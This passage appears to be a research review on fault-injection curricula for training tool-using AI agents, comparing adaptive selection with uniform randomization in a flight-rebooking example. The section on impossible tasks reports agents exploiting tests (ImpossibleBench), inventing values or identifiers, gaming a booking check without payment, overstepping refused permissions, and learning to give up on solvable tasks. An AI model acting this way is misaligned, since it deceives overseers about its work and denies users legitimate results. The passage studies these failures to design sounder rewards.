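The checks matter most when the trainer favours faults that the agent often fails to handle. Rutherford and colleagues found that ranking levels by failure rate worked well when they sampled only solvable levels, and badly when they didn't. They give no figures for the bad result, so the size of the drop is unknown.

The restriction helps in the flight example because, once F4 is gone, ranking the faults by failure rate gives the same order as ranking them by regret.

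Even a small share of unsolvable faults left after filtering can take up much of training. Suppose 200 of 1,000 faults are unsolvable, and a check removes 90% of them while keeping all the solvable ones. The 20 that remain are only 2.4% of the 820 faults left, but the agent fails them every time, so they rank highest by difficulty. If the trainer uses the top 50 faults, unsolvable ones could make up 40% of training. Ranking by learnability is less affected, because unsolvable faults score zero as long as the final check works.

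### How NoisyAgent and AgentPerturb keep tasks valid

When NoisyAgent disturbs the user's instructions, it keeps the underlying goal fixed so that the task stays solvable. For tool faults, Chen and colleagues claim only that the interaction can continue. Their generator alters a random subset of tool responses, and a retry will often fix the problem, but the method doesn't guarantee a way around a fault in a tool that has no substitute.

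Mixing in clean rollouts limits the harm. On delivery tasks with noise, the 8-billion-parameter agent succeeded 21.5% of the time after training with the full method, 16.0% after training without noise, and 13.25% after training with noise in every rollout. Noise in every rollout was therefore worse than none, but the experiment can't show whether impossible tasks or merely difficult ones caused the drop.

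*AgentPerturb* checks each altered task individually. Xu and colleagues use a language model that took no part in writing the change, and it must confirm four things:

- Only one part of the task has changed: the user's request, the written procedures, the earlier conversation or the tool descriptions.
- The goal and the correct answer are the same as before.
- At least one route still leads to that answer.
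- The altered task runs.

A task that fails any check is regenerated. If the change removes information, the verifier has to specify how the agent could recover it. In one finance task, Xu and colleagues deleted a number that the calculation needed and adapted the evaluation so that a simulated user would supply it if asked. The correct answer stayed at $5,871.6 million, but the agent didn't ask for the number and answered $2,097 million.

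When a fault introduces incorrect information, the verifier must confirm that the agent can detect or repair the error during the task. This would exclude the two payment timeouts. But the verifier mostly judges solvability by reading, so it could accept a recovery that fails in practice. Running a reference program or a solver after the verifier's check would be safer for a training curriculum.

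### Keeping faults realistic

Incident logs are the obvious source for how often each fault should occur, but they have gaps. A service logs outages but may never record that it returned an old price. Rare faults may also be missing by chance. If 10,000 logged bookings contain no payment outage, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence.

Given such frequencies, an adversary can lose reward for choosing unlikely faults. Adaptive stress testing, which engineers developed for safety-critical systems, is built on this idea. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describes it as a search for the most likely path to a failure, and tested it on a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as

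maximize P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ) subject to sₜ ∈ E

where each s is a state of the simulation, each a is a disturbance chosen by the adversary, and E is the set of failures, such as collisions. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains how reinforcement learning solves it. After each step, the simulator returns the likelihood of the disturbance and whether a failure has occurred, and the reward combines the two. The likelihood part is proportional to the log probability, so adding up the rewards over a run corresponds to multiplying the probabilities. A run that ends without a failure incurs a penalty.

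In the flight example, the agent fails only some of the time, so a simple version multiplies how often a fault occurs by how often the agent fails under it. The frequencies in the table are invented.

| Fault | Occurrences per 1,000 bookings | Failures per 1,000 bookings | Avoidable failures per 1,000 bookings |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1: timeout | 60 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| F2: search outage | 10 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
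| F3: stale price | 5 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| F4: payment outage | 8 | 8.0 | 0 |
| F5: duplicated field | 100 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

Weighting by likelihood doesn't remove F4, which causes the most failures, so a realism control can't replace a solvability check. The last column instead multiplies frequency by regret, which counts only failures the reference solver would have avoided. F2 then ranks first, ahead of F3, which has slightly higher regret but occurs half as often. Lee's extension, differential adaptive stress testing, similarly looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another.

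Full likelihood weighting may be too strong for training, since an adversary should find rare weaknesses as well as common ones. The trainer can soften the weighting by ranking faults by regret × qᵝ, where q is a fault's frequency and β sets how much frequency counts. The trainer then chooses F3 with β = 0, F2 with β = 1, and F1 with β = 2.

The likelihood penalty also discourages combining faults. If search outages and stale prices were independent, they would occur together in only 5 of every 100,000 bookings. But real faults often share a cause, and a single network failure can take down search and payment together. A limit on the number of separate causes would allow this while still excluding unrelated faults that happen at once. Many trainers would find it simpler to cap the number of simultaneous faults, but that could exclude realistic combinations.

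Experts can catch problems that frequencies don't reveal. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) uses their judgment to guide the adversary's search. More often, experts review the results. Luo and colleagues checked that the scenarios in their 60 pairs of test tasks were plausible and that the tools behaved consistently, and revised the pairs where necessary. For *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, three people reviewed 100 pairs of tasks and judged 94–98% of them valid.

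Nobody can review thousands of faults by hand, so a trainer would have to inspect a sample. The sample should come from the faults the curriculum selects, not from everything the generator produces. A selection rule that favours faults the agent fails on will also pick out broken ones, so they are more common in training than in the generator's output.

### When the curriculum distorts expectations

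Realistic faults can still train the wrong behavior if they appear at unrealistic rates. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, give the example of a self-driving car on roads with ice it can't see. If most roads in training are icy, the car learns to drive slowly everywhere, even in fair weather.

The payment timeouts carry the same risk. Suppose the agent can't check whether a charge went through, and in real use the charge has failed in 80% of these timeouts. Paying again is then the best guess. If the charge has failed in only 30% of the curriculum's timeouts, the agent learns not to pay again, which is right in 70% of timeouts in training but only 20% in real use.

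Distorting how often faults occur in training matters only for things the agent can't observe. A search outage returns a 503 error, which the agent can see, so practising it more often than it occurs doesn't change which response is best.

The simplest correction is to sample the hidden part of the environment from its real frequencies and let the curriculum choose everything else. Jiang and colleagues call this naive grounding. They tested it on a task in which the agent crosses several rooms and then must eat the correct one of two fruits without knowing which is correct. Ordinary regret-based replay kept changing the correct fruit, because regret was higher on levels where the correct fruit was the one the agent neglected, and it did worse than training on random levels. Replay with naive grounding did best, because the curriculum could still increase the number of rooms.

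However, naive grounding prevents the curriculum from giving extra practice on rare hidden conditions. Jiang and colleagues' own method, SAMPLR, allows the practice but corrects the lesson:

1. The curriculum picks a level, for example a road with a lot of ice, and the car drives on it.
2. At each step, the trainer works out how likely each hidden condition would be in reality, given what the car has experienced so far.
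3. It draws a hidden condition from those probabilities and simulates the car's chosen action under it.
4. The car learns from the simulated result, while the actual drive continues on the original road.

The car therefore practises on icy roads but bases its expectations on realistic odds of ice. The table gives average scores on racing tracks over ten training runs. The car scores higher by covering more of the track or driving faster. In the realistic mixture, about 6% of the road is icy on average.

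| Ice on the test tracks | Random levels | Regret-based replay | Replay with naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic mixture | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR matched naive grounding in realistic conditions and did better with more ice. Uncorrected replay did worst throughout because, contrary to expectation, it showed the car less ice than random sampling did. This probably happened because cars can score higher on ice-free tracks and regret grows with the achievable score. A curriculum can therefore overrepresent or underrepresent hard conditions, and the trainer should measure the distortion rather than assume its direction.

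SAMPLR needs known real-world frequencies and a simulator that can return to any state. It also corrects each step separately using a value network, so it doesn't fit GRPO, which assigns one advantage to a whole rollout. Naive grounding is probably more practical for tool-using agents. For example, the curriculum could set how often payment calls time out, while incident logs provide the rate at which the charge goes through despite a timeout.

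### What agents do when a task is impossible

When the reward depends only on completion, an impossible fault wastes rollouts. If the agent can get the reward without doing the task, the fault also rewards cheating. In *ImpossibleBench*, an agent can pass only by violating the specification, so every pass counts as cheating. On real software projects, GPT-5 exploited the tests in 76% of tasks where one expected value was wrong and in 54% of tasks where two tests contradicted each other, although the instructions discouraged it. On small programming problems with one wrong value, it did so in 2.9% of tasks.

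Zhong and colleagues also found that how often agents cheat depends a lot on what they are told and allowed to do. On small problems with contradictory tests, stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%. On the larger projects, letting agents stop and flag the task for a human reduced cheating from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for OpenAI's o3, but helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. These models are all from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

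A related problem is that agents sometimes invent results. Xu and colleagues examined 30 runs in which an agent failed an altered task after solving the original. In 27, the agent never mentioned that anything might be wrong. Most often it carried a corrupted value into its answer, and sometimes it made up an identifier. But the altered tasks were solvable, so the runs show that agents overlook bad data, not how they respond to impossible tasks.

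None of these experiments trained an agent on impossible tasks, but the way GRPO works strongly suggests that such training would make the behaviour more common. Suppose the final check tests only for a booking record, and under F4 one rollout in eight creates the record without a payment. Only that rollout receives a reward, so the update makes its actions more likely. Adaptive selection would add to the problem, because once the agent exploits the check in 10% of rollouts, F4 has the same learnability as F1 and the curriculum starts to select F4 more often.

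Access restrictions raise a similar concern, though the evidence is more indirect. Cheng and colleagues observe that existing evaluations mainly reward persistence and completed tasks, but their study didn't cover what agents do when they lack permission. Still, an agent rewarded for getting around every outage has no reason to treat a refused permission differently. The agent should respond to F2 by switching to the partner search, but it shouldn't use someone else's account after being refused access. The trainer should therefore check the agent's actions as well as the final booking, and give no reward if the agent did something forbidden to make the booking.

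### Should F4 stay in the curriculum?

The reason to remove F4 is that, under a completion reward, the agent learns nothing from it at best and is rewarded for cheating at worst. If the agent is instead rewarded for stopping, it may learn to give up on hard tasks that it could have completed.

The case for keeping F4 is that real payment services fail, and the agent has to respond when they do. Current agents are often bad at this. Cheng and colleagues told nine models to judge whether a task was possible before starting it. The models wrongly continued with 23.5% to 73.9% of the impossible tasks on average, and one did so in 99.1% of the customer-service tasks. F4 is harder to recognize in advance because the agent discovers the fault only when it tries to pay. *AgentAbstain* includes tasks like this, in which the reason to stop appears only after some tool calls.

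A different reward can turn F4 into a useful fault. There are several good ways for the agent to finish:

- **An accurate report.** It tells the traveller that payment is down and that there is no new booking.
- **A safe stop.** It makes no duplicate charges and leaves the old reservation as it was.
- **A request for help.** It asks the traveller or a member of staff how to proceed.

If any of these earns a reward of 1, the agent no longer fails on F4 every time. An agent that finishes properly in 40% of rollouts has a learnability of 0.24 on F4, and the trainer can select F4 like any other fault.

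The share of impossible tasks then has to be chosen carefully. Suppose the main search is down, and in 30% of rollouts every other source of flights is down too. In the rest, an agent that tries the partner search succeeds 45% of the time. Giving up immediately earns an average reward of 0.30, and trying without ever reporting a failure earns 0.315. Trying first and reporting only if nothing works earns 0.615, and it is the best policy whatever the share. But if half the tasks are impossible, giving up earns 0.50 and trying without reporting earns only 0.225, so an agent that hasn't yet learned to try first and then report could easily settle on giving up.

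HERA offers some evidence that agents can improve at both stopping on impossible tasks and completing possible ones. Luo and colleagues pair each possible task with an impossible version that has the same request, so an agent that always stops or always continues fails half the time. They add a new batch of pairs to the training pool only if the agent wrongly continues on enough of the impossible tasks. On 60 new pairs, correct stopping rose from 61.7% to 83.3%, and completion of the possible tasks rose from 68.3% to 76.7%.

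Luo and colleagues got these gains by changing the software around the model, such as its prompts, memory and control logic, without changing the model's weights. It is still unclear whether reinforcement learning with the same pairs would work as well. Even so, keeping a small share of faults like F4 seems better than removing them all, provided that the agent is rewarded for a good ending.

If the trainer can check only for a valid booking, F4 should be removed. If the trainer can also check reports, a program should compare them with the database, because an agent could otherwise earn the reward by claiming an outage that never happened. The check should still accept a valid booking made by permitted means, because some faults labelled impossible will turn out to be solvable, and the agent shouldn't lose its reward for solving them.

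## Does adaptive selection beat uniform randomization?

Removing unsolvable faults makes uniform randomization harder to beat. When the trainer draws all five flight faults equally often, about 52% of groups of eight rollouts are mixed. Without F4, the payment outage, the share rises to 65%. A trainer who knows to choose F2 and F3 gets 91%, so the solvability check provides a third of the improvement without adapting to the agent. If an experiment applies the check only to the adaptive method, the measured benefit of adaptation will include that third.

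### What a fair test would hold equal

The adaptive and random trainers should use the same tasks, fault catalogue and solvability check. The random trainer should also get every improvement that doesn't depend on the agent's results, such as a share of clean rollouts, advantages computed separately for clean and faulty rollouts, and a well-tuned fault rate. Otherwise the adaptive method may do better only because the random baseline is badly set up.

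The two trainers should also use the same total compute, including what the adaptive one uses for scoring. If each has 100,000 rollouts and scoring faults takes 20,000, the adaptive trainer has 80,000 left for training, while the random trainer can use all 100,000. Compute can differ even when the number of rollouts is equal, because some rollouts are longer. On retail tasks with disturbances, the agent that Chen and colleagues trained with their NoisyAgent method wrote about 15% more text per task than one trained the ordinary way.

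Each method needs several training runs, because two runs with identical settings can end with different success rates. Suppose success rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Detecting a true difference of 5 points between methods, at two standard errors, then takes three runs per method. Detecting a difference of 1.5 points takes 32 runs per method, which few groups could afford with language models.

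The trainer should then test the agents on clean tasks, familiar faults, and faults that neither agent encountered in training. For the rebooking task, the training catalogue could leave out every fault in which a confirmation gets lost, and the test could include them. Success on those faults would suggest that the agent has learned to verify its actions and not just to recognize a few error messages.

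Another control would separate the effect of adaptation from the effect of the schedule it produces. The trainer records which faults the adaptive method chose in each round for one agent, then trains a second agent on the same sequence, regardless of the second agent's results. If the second agent does as well as the first, a fixed schedule would have been enough.

### Testing an agent on its worst levels

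Rutherford and colleagues compared adaptive methods with random levels in navigation and grid tasks. In the hardest test for the established methods, four simulated robots moved through the same map, and neither prioritized replay nor ACCEL beat random levels. Sampling for Learnability, which trains on levels that the agent solves about half the time, beat all of them on hand-designed maps with one to ten robots and on 100 random maps.

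The multi-robot comparison gave each method five training runs and the same number of policy updates, but not the same compute. On one type of graphics card, Sampling for Learnability took about 25 hours and ACCEL about 18. In the single-robot comparison, the researchers gave Sampling for Learnability fewer updates so that its total time matched ACCEL's, which makes that comparison fairer.

They also introduced a test aimed at an agent's weaknesses, based on the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance that averages the worst outcomes. It works as follows:

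1. Generate 10,000 random levels, all solvable.
2. Run the trained agent ten times on each and record its success rate.
3. Pick the α% of levels where it did worst.
4. Run the agent again on those levels and report its average success rate.

If W is the set of levels picked in step 3, the result estimates

CVaR(α) = (1/|W|) · Σ p(π, θ), summed over the θ in W

Step 4 is necessary because the worst of many noisy measurements are partly due to bad luck.

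The researchers identify each trained agent's worst levels separately, so two methods may be tested on different levels. This shows how bad an agent's weak spots are and prevents a designer's choice of test levels from favouring one method. With small values of α, the test covers only the weakest spots, and α = 100% gives the ordinary average.

In single-robot navigation, all the methods did about equally well at α = 100%, but the learnability method did better over a wide range of smaller values. In the ordinary maze benchmark, most methods also did about equally well on the hand-designed test mazes, and the learnability method was clearly ahead only on the worst cases. Reporting only average success would have missed most of its advantage, though a user who cares only about the average would have gained little from the adaptive method.

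Rutherford and colleagues tuned the main training settings for random levels and then used them for every method, so the random baseline was not poorly tuned. But random selection included unsolvable levels, while levels the agent never solves get a learnability of zero. Avoiding impossible levels therefore explains some of learnability's advantage, but not all of it, because a version that gave equal scores to all levels with success rates between 0 and 1 did worse than ordinary learnability.

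A similar test for tool faults would need fewer cases. With 500 solvable faults, ten rollouts for each, and ten more for the worst 50, it would take 5,500 rollouts per trained agent, or 66,000 tool calls. The result would still be slightly optimistic, because some easy faults that the agent failed by chance would take the place of harder ones among the 50. The solvability check also matters here, because if the 500 included 50 payment outages like F4, every agent would score zero at α = 10%.

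### Why selection helped so much in navigation

The agent learned little from most random navigation levels. Its median success rate on the levels that the learnability method sampled was 99%, so it had already mastered at least half of them. Selecting from those samples raised mean learnability, averaged over training, from 0.01 to 0.22, about a twentyfold increase.

The flight example offers much less room for improvement. The five faults have an average learnability of 0.105, and the best, F2, has 0.2475, so even perfect selection could raise the average by a factor of only 2.4. A large catalogue with many trivial or impossible combinations would be closer to the navigation case.

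Results on easier levels give some support to this explanation. When Rutherford and colleagues halved the maximum number of walls in the mazes, random levels became competitive with the adaptive methods. In navigation, the learnability method kept its advantage when the maximum density of obstacles was halved, probably because steering around even a few obstacles is hard for the robot. The number of obstacles is therefore a poor guide to whether selection will help, which depends on how many random levels the agent can still learn from.

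### Random levels in the DEGen experiments

Mead and colleagues compared the methods more recently and in a wider range of conditions. Agents trained on random levels succeeded in 76% of attempts in unseen mazes, 52% in mazes where they had to find a key, and none in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The table shows how many percentage points each adaptive method gained or lost relative to training on random levels.

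| Method and score | Mazes | Mazes with key | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritized replay, PVL | −1 | −49 | +13 |
| Prioritized replay, MaxMC | +7 | −23 | +36 |
| Prioritized replay, MNA | +16 | +32 | +36 |
| ACCEL, PVL | +11 | −7 | +16 |
| ACCEL, MaxMC | +10 | +20 | +51 |
| ACCEL, MNA | +15 | +38 | +21 |
| Sampling for Learnability | +12 | +16 | +2 |
| DEGen, MNA | +20 | +41 | +49 |
| Generator that builds the whole maze first, MNA | −42 | −44 | Not tested |

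The choice of score for selecting levels mattered more than the decision to adapt. In the mazes with a key, prioritized replay did 32 points better than random levels when it used one score and 49 points worse when it used another.

The learned generators were also unreliable. DEGen had the best results in both kinds of maze, but the generator that designed each maze in advance did far worse than random levels. When Mead and colleagues trained DEGen with PVL or MaxMC instead of MNA, it did no better than random levels and usually worse. In their tests, PAIRED roughly matched random levels in ordinary mazes but did extremely poorly in mazes where the agent needed a key. They suggest that PAIRED's antagonist rarely learned to use the key either, so the adversary had no incentive to propose mazes that required it.

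These comparisons hold the number of policy updates constant, not training time. In the mazes with a key, training took 12 hours with random levels and 26 with DEGen, so a random baseline given 26 hours might have closed some of the gap. Prioritized replay took about 7 hours, which makes its 32-point gain with MNA more convincing than DEGen's 41-point gain. The times are only roughly comparable because the methods use two different code libraries.

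Random selection failed completely in Sokoban, where most random puzzles are impossible. A solvability check would help, so the result doesn't show how adaptive selection compares with random selection from solvable puzzles.

### The closest test with tool faults

Chen and colleagues came closest to testing adaptive selection with language models and tool faults. In their ablation, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model with different parts of NoisyAgent removed, then tested it on delivery tasks. The scores are average success rates over four runs.

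| Version | Success with disturbances | Success without disturbances | Disturbed tasks solved at least once in four runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 21.50% | 22.25% | 34% |
| Fixed difficulty, no schedule | 20.00% | 21.50% | 31% |
| Training without disturbances | 16.00% | 21.25% | 26% |
| Disturbances in every rollout | 13.25% | 14.75% | 21% |
| No reinforcement learning | 11.75% | 13.75% | 18% |

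The full method scored 5.5 points higher than training without disturbances. Disturbances of a fixed difficulty gave 4 of those points, and the schedule gave the other 1.5. Removing the clean rollouts lowered the score by 8.25 points, so mixing them in mattered far more than scheduling. A random baseline without clean rollouts would have made the full method look much better than it was.

The 1.5-point difference could easily be due to chance. The scores are consistent with a test of 100 tasks with four attempts each, in which case the full method succeeded 86 times out of 400 and the fixed version 80 times. If all the attempts were independent, the difference would have a standard error of 2.9 points.

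That estimate is too high for a repeat on the same tasks, because the agents never solved about two-thirds of them. If the agents had no chance of solving those tasks, the tasks would add no random variation. Counting only the tasks that each agent solved at least once reduces the standard error to 1.9 points, which is still larger than the difference. At 95% confidence, the results are compatible with anything from the fixed version being 2 points better to the schedule being 5 points better.

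Reliably measuring a difference of 1.5 points would take about 2,700 attempts per version instead of 400, even before accounting for variation between training runs. The four runs probably don't measure that variation. The researchers also report how many tasks the model solved at least once, which suggests that the runs were repeated tests of one trained model.

By the same method, the differences of 5.5 and 8.25 points are about 3 and 4.6 standard errors, so it is fairly clear that the disturbances helped and that removing the clean rollouts hurt, at least for these trained models.

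Even a larger advantage for the schedule wouldn't prove that adaptation caused it. The full method raises the difficulty gradually and uses the agent's results to decide when, while the fixed version does neither. Testing a version that raises the difficulty at preset times would separate the effect of adaptation from that of gradual increase. The result also depends on which fixed difficulty the researchers chose, since a milder or harsher one might have done better.

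The main experiments are broader, but they support training on faults in general, not selecting them adaptively, because the baseline trained without any disturbances. Chen and colleagues compared NoisyAgent with this baseline, GSPO, a relative of GRPO on which they built their method, in six domains and with two model sizes. NoisyAgent scored higher in all 12 comparisons with disturbances, by an average of 3.8 points for the smaller model and 4.7 for the larger one. It also scored higher in all 12 without disturbances, by an average of 1.3 and 1.8 points, respectively.

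The test faults were also mostly of the same broad kinds that NoisyAgent uses in training: failed, incomplete, misleading and redundant tool responses. The tasks were new to the agent, since it trained in separate synthetic environments, but the experiment doesn't show how well it would handle an entirely new kind of fault.

### Adapting tasks instead of faults

GenEnv has a better control for adaptation, although it generates tasks, not faults. Guo and colleagues compared their trained simulator with an untrained one that wrote new tasks in every epoch. The untrained simulator is close to uniform randomization because the way it generates tasks doesn't change with the agent's results.

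Training the simulator improved the agent's score by 12.3%, but Guo and colleagues don't make clear whether this is a relative improvement or a difference in percentage points. The agent from the full method scored 0.458 on the validation tasks. The agent from the untrained simulator would therefore have scored about 0.41 if the improvement is relative (an advantage of about 5 percentage points), or 0.335 if it is in percentage points.

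The gain may come from better tasks as well as better-matched difficulty. An untrained simulator can write tasks with wrong answer keys, which the agent fails however well it acts. Training the simulator to write tasks that the agent solves 50% of the time discourages these faulty tasks as well as tasks that are merely too hard. An experiment could separate the two effects by training a simulator with one agent, freezing it, and using it to train another agent from the start. The frozen simulator would keep any general improvement in task quality but wouldn't adapt to the new agent.

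GenEnv's tests also provide little evidence about whether agents can recover from faults. Guo and colleagues split the multi-turn household tasks in one benchmark into single steps, and scored each turn separately in a tool-calling benchmark. An agent can do well on such tests without having to notice that an earlier call failed, find another route and complete the task. In the flight example, a test like this would check whether the agent calls the partner search correctly when prompted, but not whether it ends up with a valid booking.

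SEAL adapts the hints that an agent receives during training to the agent's failures. Hu and colleagues compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same number of rollouts, reward and training settings, and removed all hints before testing. SEAL scored 9.5 points higher on 400 test tasks, a difference of almost three standard errors, leaving aside variation between training runs. But the agent with ordinary training got no hints, so the gain could come from having hints, whether or not they matched the agent's failures.

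Hu and colleagues also tested SEAL's two parts, the changed interface and the weighting of trajectories, separately and together. They estimate that the combination gained 5 points more than the sum of the separate gains. This estimate combines four success rates. If each rate comes from 400 independent attempts, the estimate's standard error is about 4.8 points, so the evidence for an extra benefit is weak. A more direct test of adaptation would give one agent hints based on its own failures and another agent the same hints in random order.

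The same problem affects several other systems. SENTINEL builds tasks from the current agent's failures, so the useful control would be tasks built from a different agent's failures. For TRUSTEE, the control would be a fixed difficulty level. LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 lacks a comparison with fixed noise.

Perturbation-augmented fine-tuning is a simpler baseline. The trainer can disturb a set of tasks at random, keep the attempts that recover, and train the agent once to imitate them. *PALADIN*'s recorded recoveries are an example. If an adaptive curriculum with reinforcement learning beat this baseline, the gain could come from the different faults, from the agent learning from its own attempts, or both. The trainer would need to also run reinforcement learning on random faults to separate the two effects.

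### When random failures do harm

Wu and colleagues injected random tool failures while training travel-planning agents and concluded that such noise can noticeably reduce performance. They varied one factor at a time, including the reward, the model size and the amount of training data, but didn't test adaptively selected failures. The study therefore doesn't show whether adaptive selection would have prevented the harm.

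The study's standard tests were 1,000 ordinary planning tasks and seven question-answering benchmarks. Tests like these can measure how much training with failures hurts performance when tools work, but not whether it helps the agent recover from failures. An agent could score a few points lower on them and still be more useful with an unreliable service.

The harm probably depends on how many rollouts contain failures. The successful example trajectories that Wu and colleagues collected before reinforcement learning averaged 9.2 tool calls. In a nine-call task, 37% of rollouts contain at least one failure if each call fails 5% of the time, and 61% do if each call fails 10% of the time. Ordinary GRPO then partly rewards agents for having met fewer failures.

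The NoisyAgent ablation fits this explanation. Training with disturbances in every rollout led to 14.75% success on clean tasks, compared with 21.25% for training without disturbances. When at most half of the rollouts had the same kinds of disturbance, success was slightly higher than with none. Researchers may therefore underrate random faults if they test them mainly without clean rollouts.

### What each comparison varies

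The table also includes comparisons from earlier sections for Q-DEG, the archive method for robot models, and for MoPPS and GPS, which predict the difficulty of mathematics problems.

| Comparison | What adapts | What it is compared with | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-robot navigation | Choice of levels by learnability | Random levels | More compute, and fewer unsolvable levels |
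| Mazes with a key | Choice or generation of levels | Random levels | Different training times |
| NoisyAgent ablation | Difficulty and share of disturbances | Fixed difficulty | Gradual increase, and chance |
| GenEnv | Generated tasks | Untrained simulator | Better-written tasks |
| SEAL | Hints and trajectory weights | No hints or weights | Help from the hints themselves |
| LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 | Difficulty and diversity of noise | No noise | Any exposure to noise |
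| TravelPlanner | Nothing | Training without tool failures | Does not test adaptation |
| Q-DEG | Archive of robot environments | Random changes | Learning by imitation of successes |
| MoPPS and GPS | Choice of mathematics problems | Uniform selection | Longer answers in some runs |

Only the NoisyAgent ablation compares an adaptive schedule of tool faults with a fixed one for a language-model agent. Of the comparisons discussed here, it also has the smallest measured advantage relative to its uncertainty. Q-DEG's lead of 7 to 12 points over random changes is stronger evidence for selection, but it comes from a very different kind of training.

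### When should uniform randomization win?

Uniform randomization should do well when the agent learns something from most random faults. Adaptive selection then has little to improve, and scoring the faults still takes compute. This is most likely when the catalogue is small, its faults are solvable, and the rollout groups are large.

How often the trainer can reuse a good fault also matters. Suppose a share u of randomly chosen task-fault pairs gives mixed groups. Finding one then takes 1/u groups on average. If the trainer can use that pair for r more mixed groups before the agent masters it, each mixed group takes an average of

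(1/u + r) / (1 + r)

groups of rollouts. This assumes that the trainer also learns from the groups it used for the search. Random selection takes 1/u groups for each mixed one. The table uses the 65% share from the four solvable flight faults and a catalogue where only 5% of the pairs are useful.

| Share of useful pairs | Reuses per pair | Groups needed with random selection | Groups needed with reuse |
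|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 65% | 4 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5% | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 5% | 4 | 20 | 4.8 |

Unless the trainer reuses the useful pairs it finds, searching by trial gains nothing over random selection, however rare those pairs are. To beat random selection without reuse, the trainer would have to predict which faults are useful before running them, for example from results on related tasks. Each of the 1,000 tasks in the TravelPlanner study came up only five times, so a fault could be reused at most four times on the same task, even if it stayed useful throughout. In simulated navigation, the trainer can use the selected levels for many updates, which favours adaptive selection.

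Adaptive selection can also lose to uniform randomization when its score consistently ranks the wrong levels highest, as happened with PVL in the mazes with a key. Uniform randomization avoids this problem because it uses no scores, and it keeps every fault in training even if the agent temporarily seems to have mastered it.

The better method also depends on the goal. If a company knows how often each fault occurs and wants the highest average success rate, it can train on faults drawn at those rates, though adaptive selection may still reach the same average sooner. In navigation, the clearest advantage of adaptive selection was on the worst levels, where failures contribute little to an ordinary average. A duplicate payment under an unusual combination of faults may be worth preventing even if it hardly affects the average, and an agent trained on faults drawn at their real rates would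 seldom practise avoiding it.
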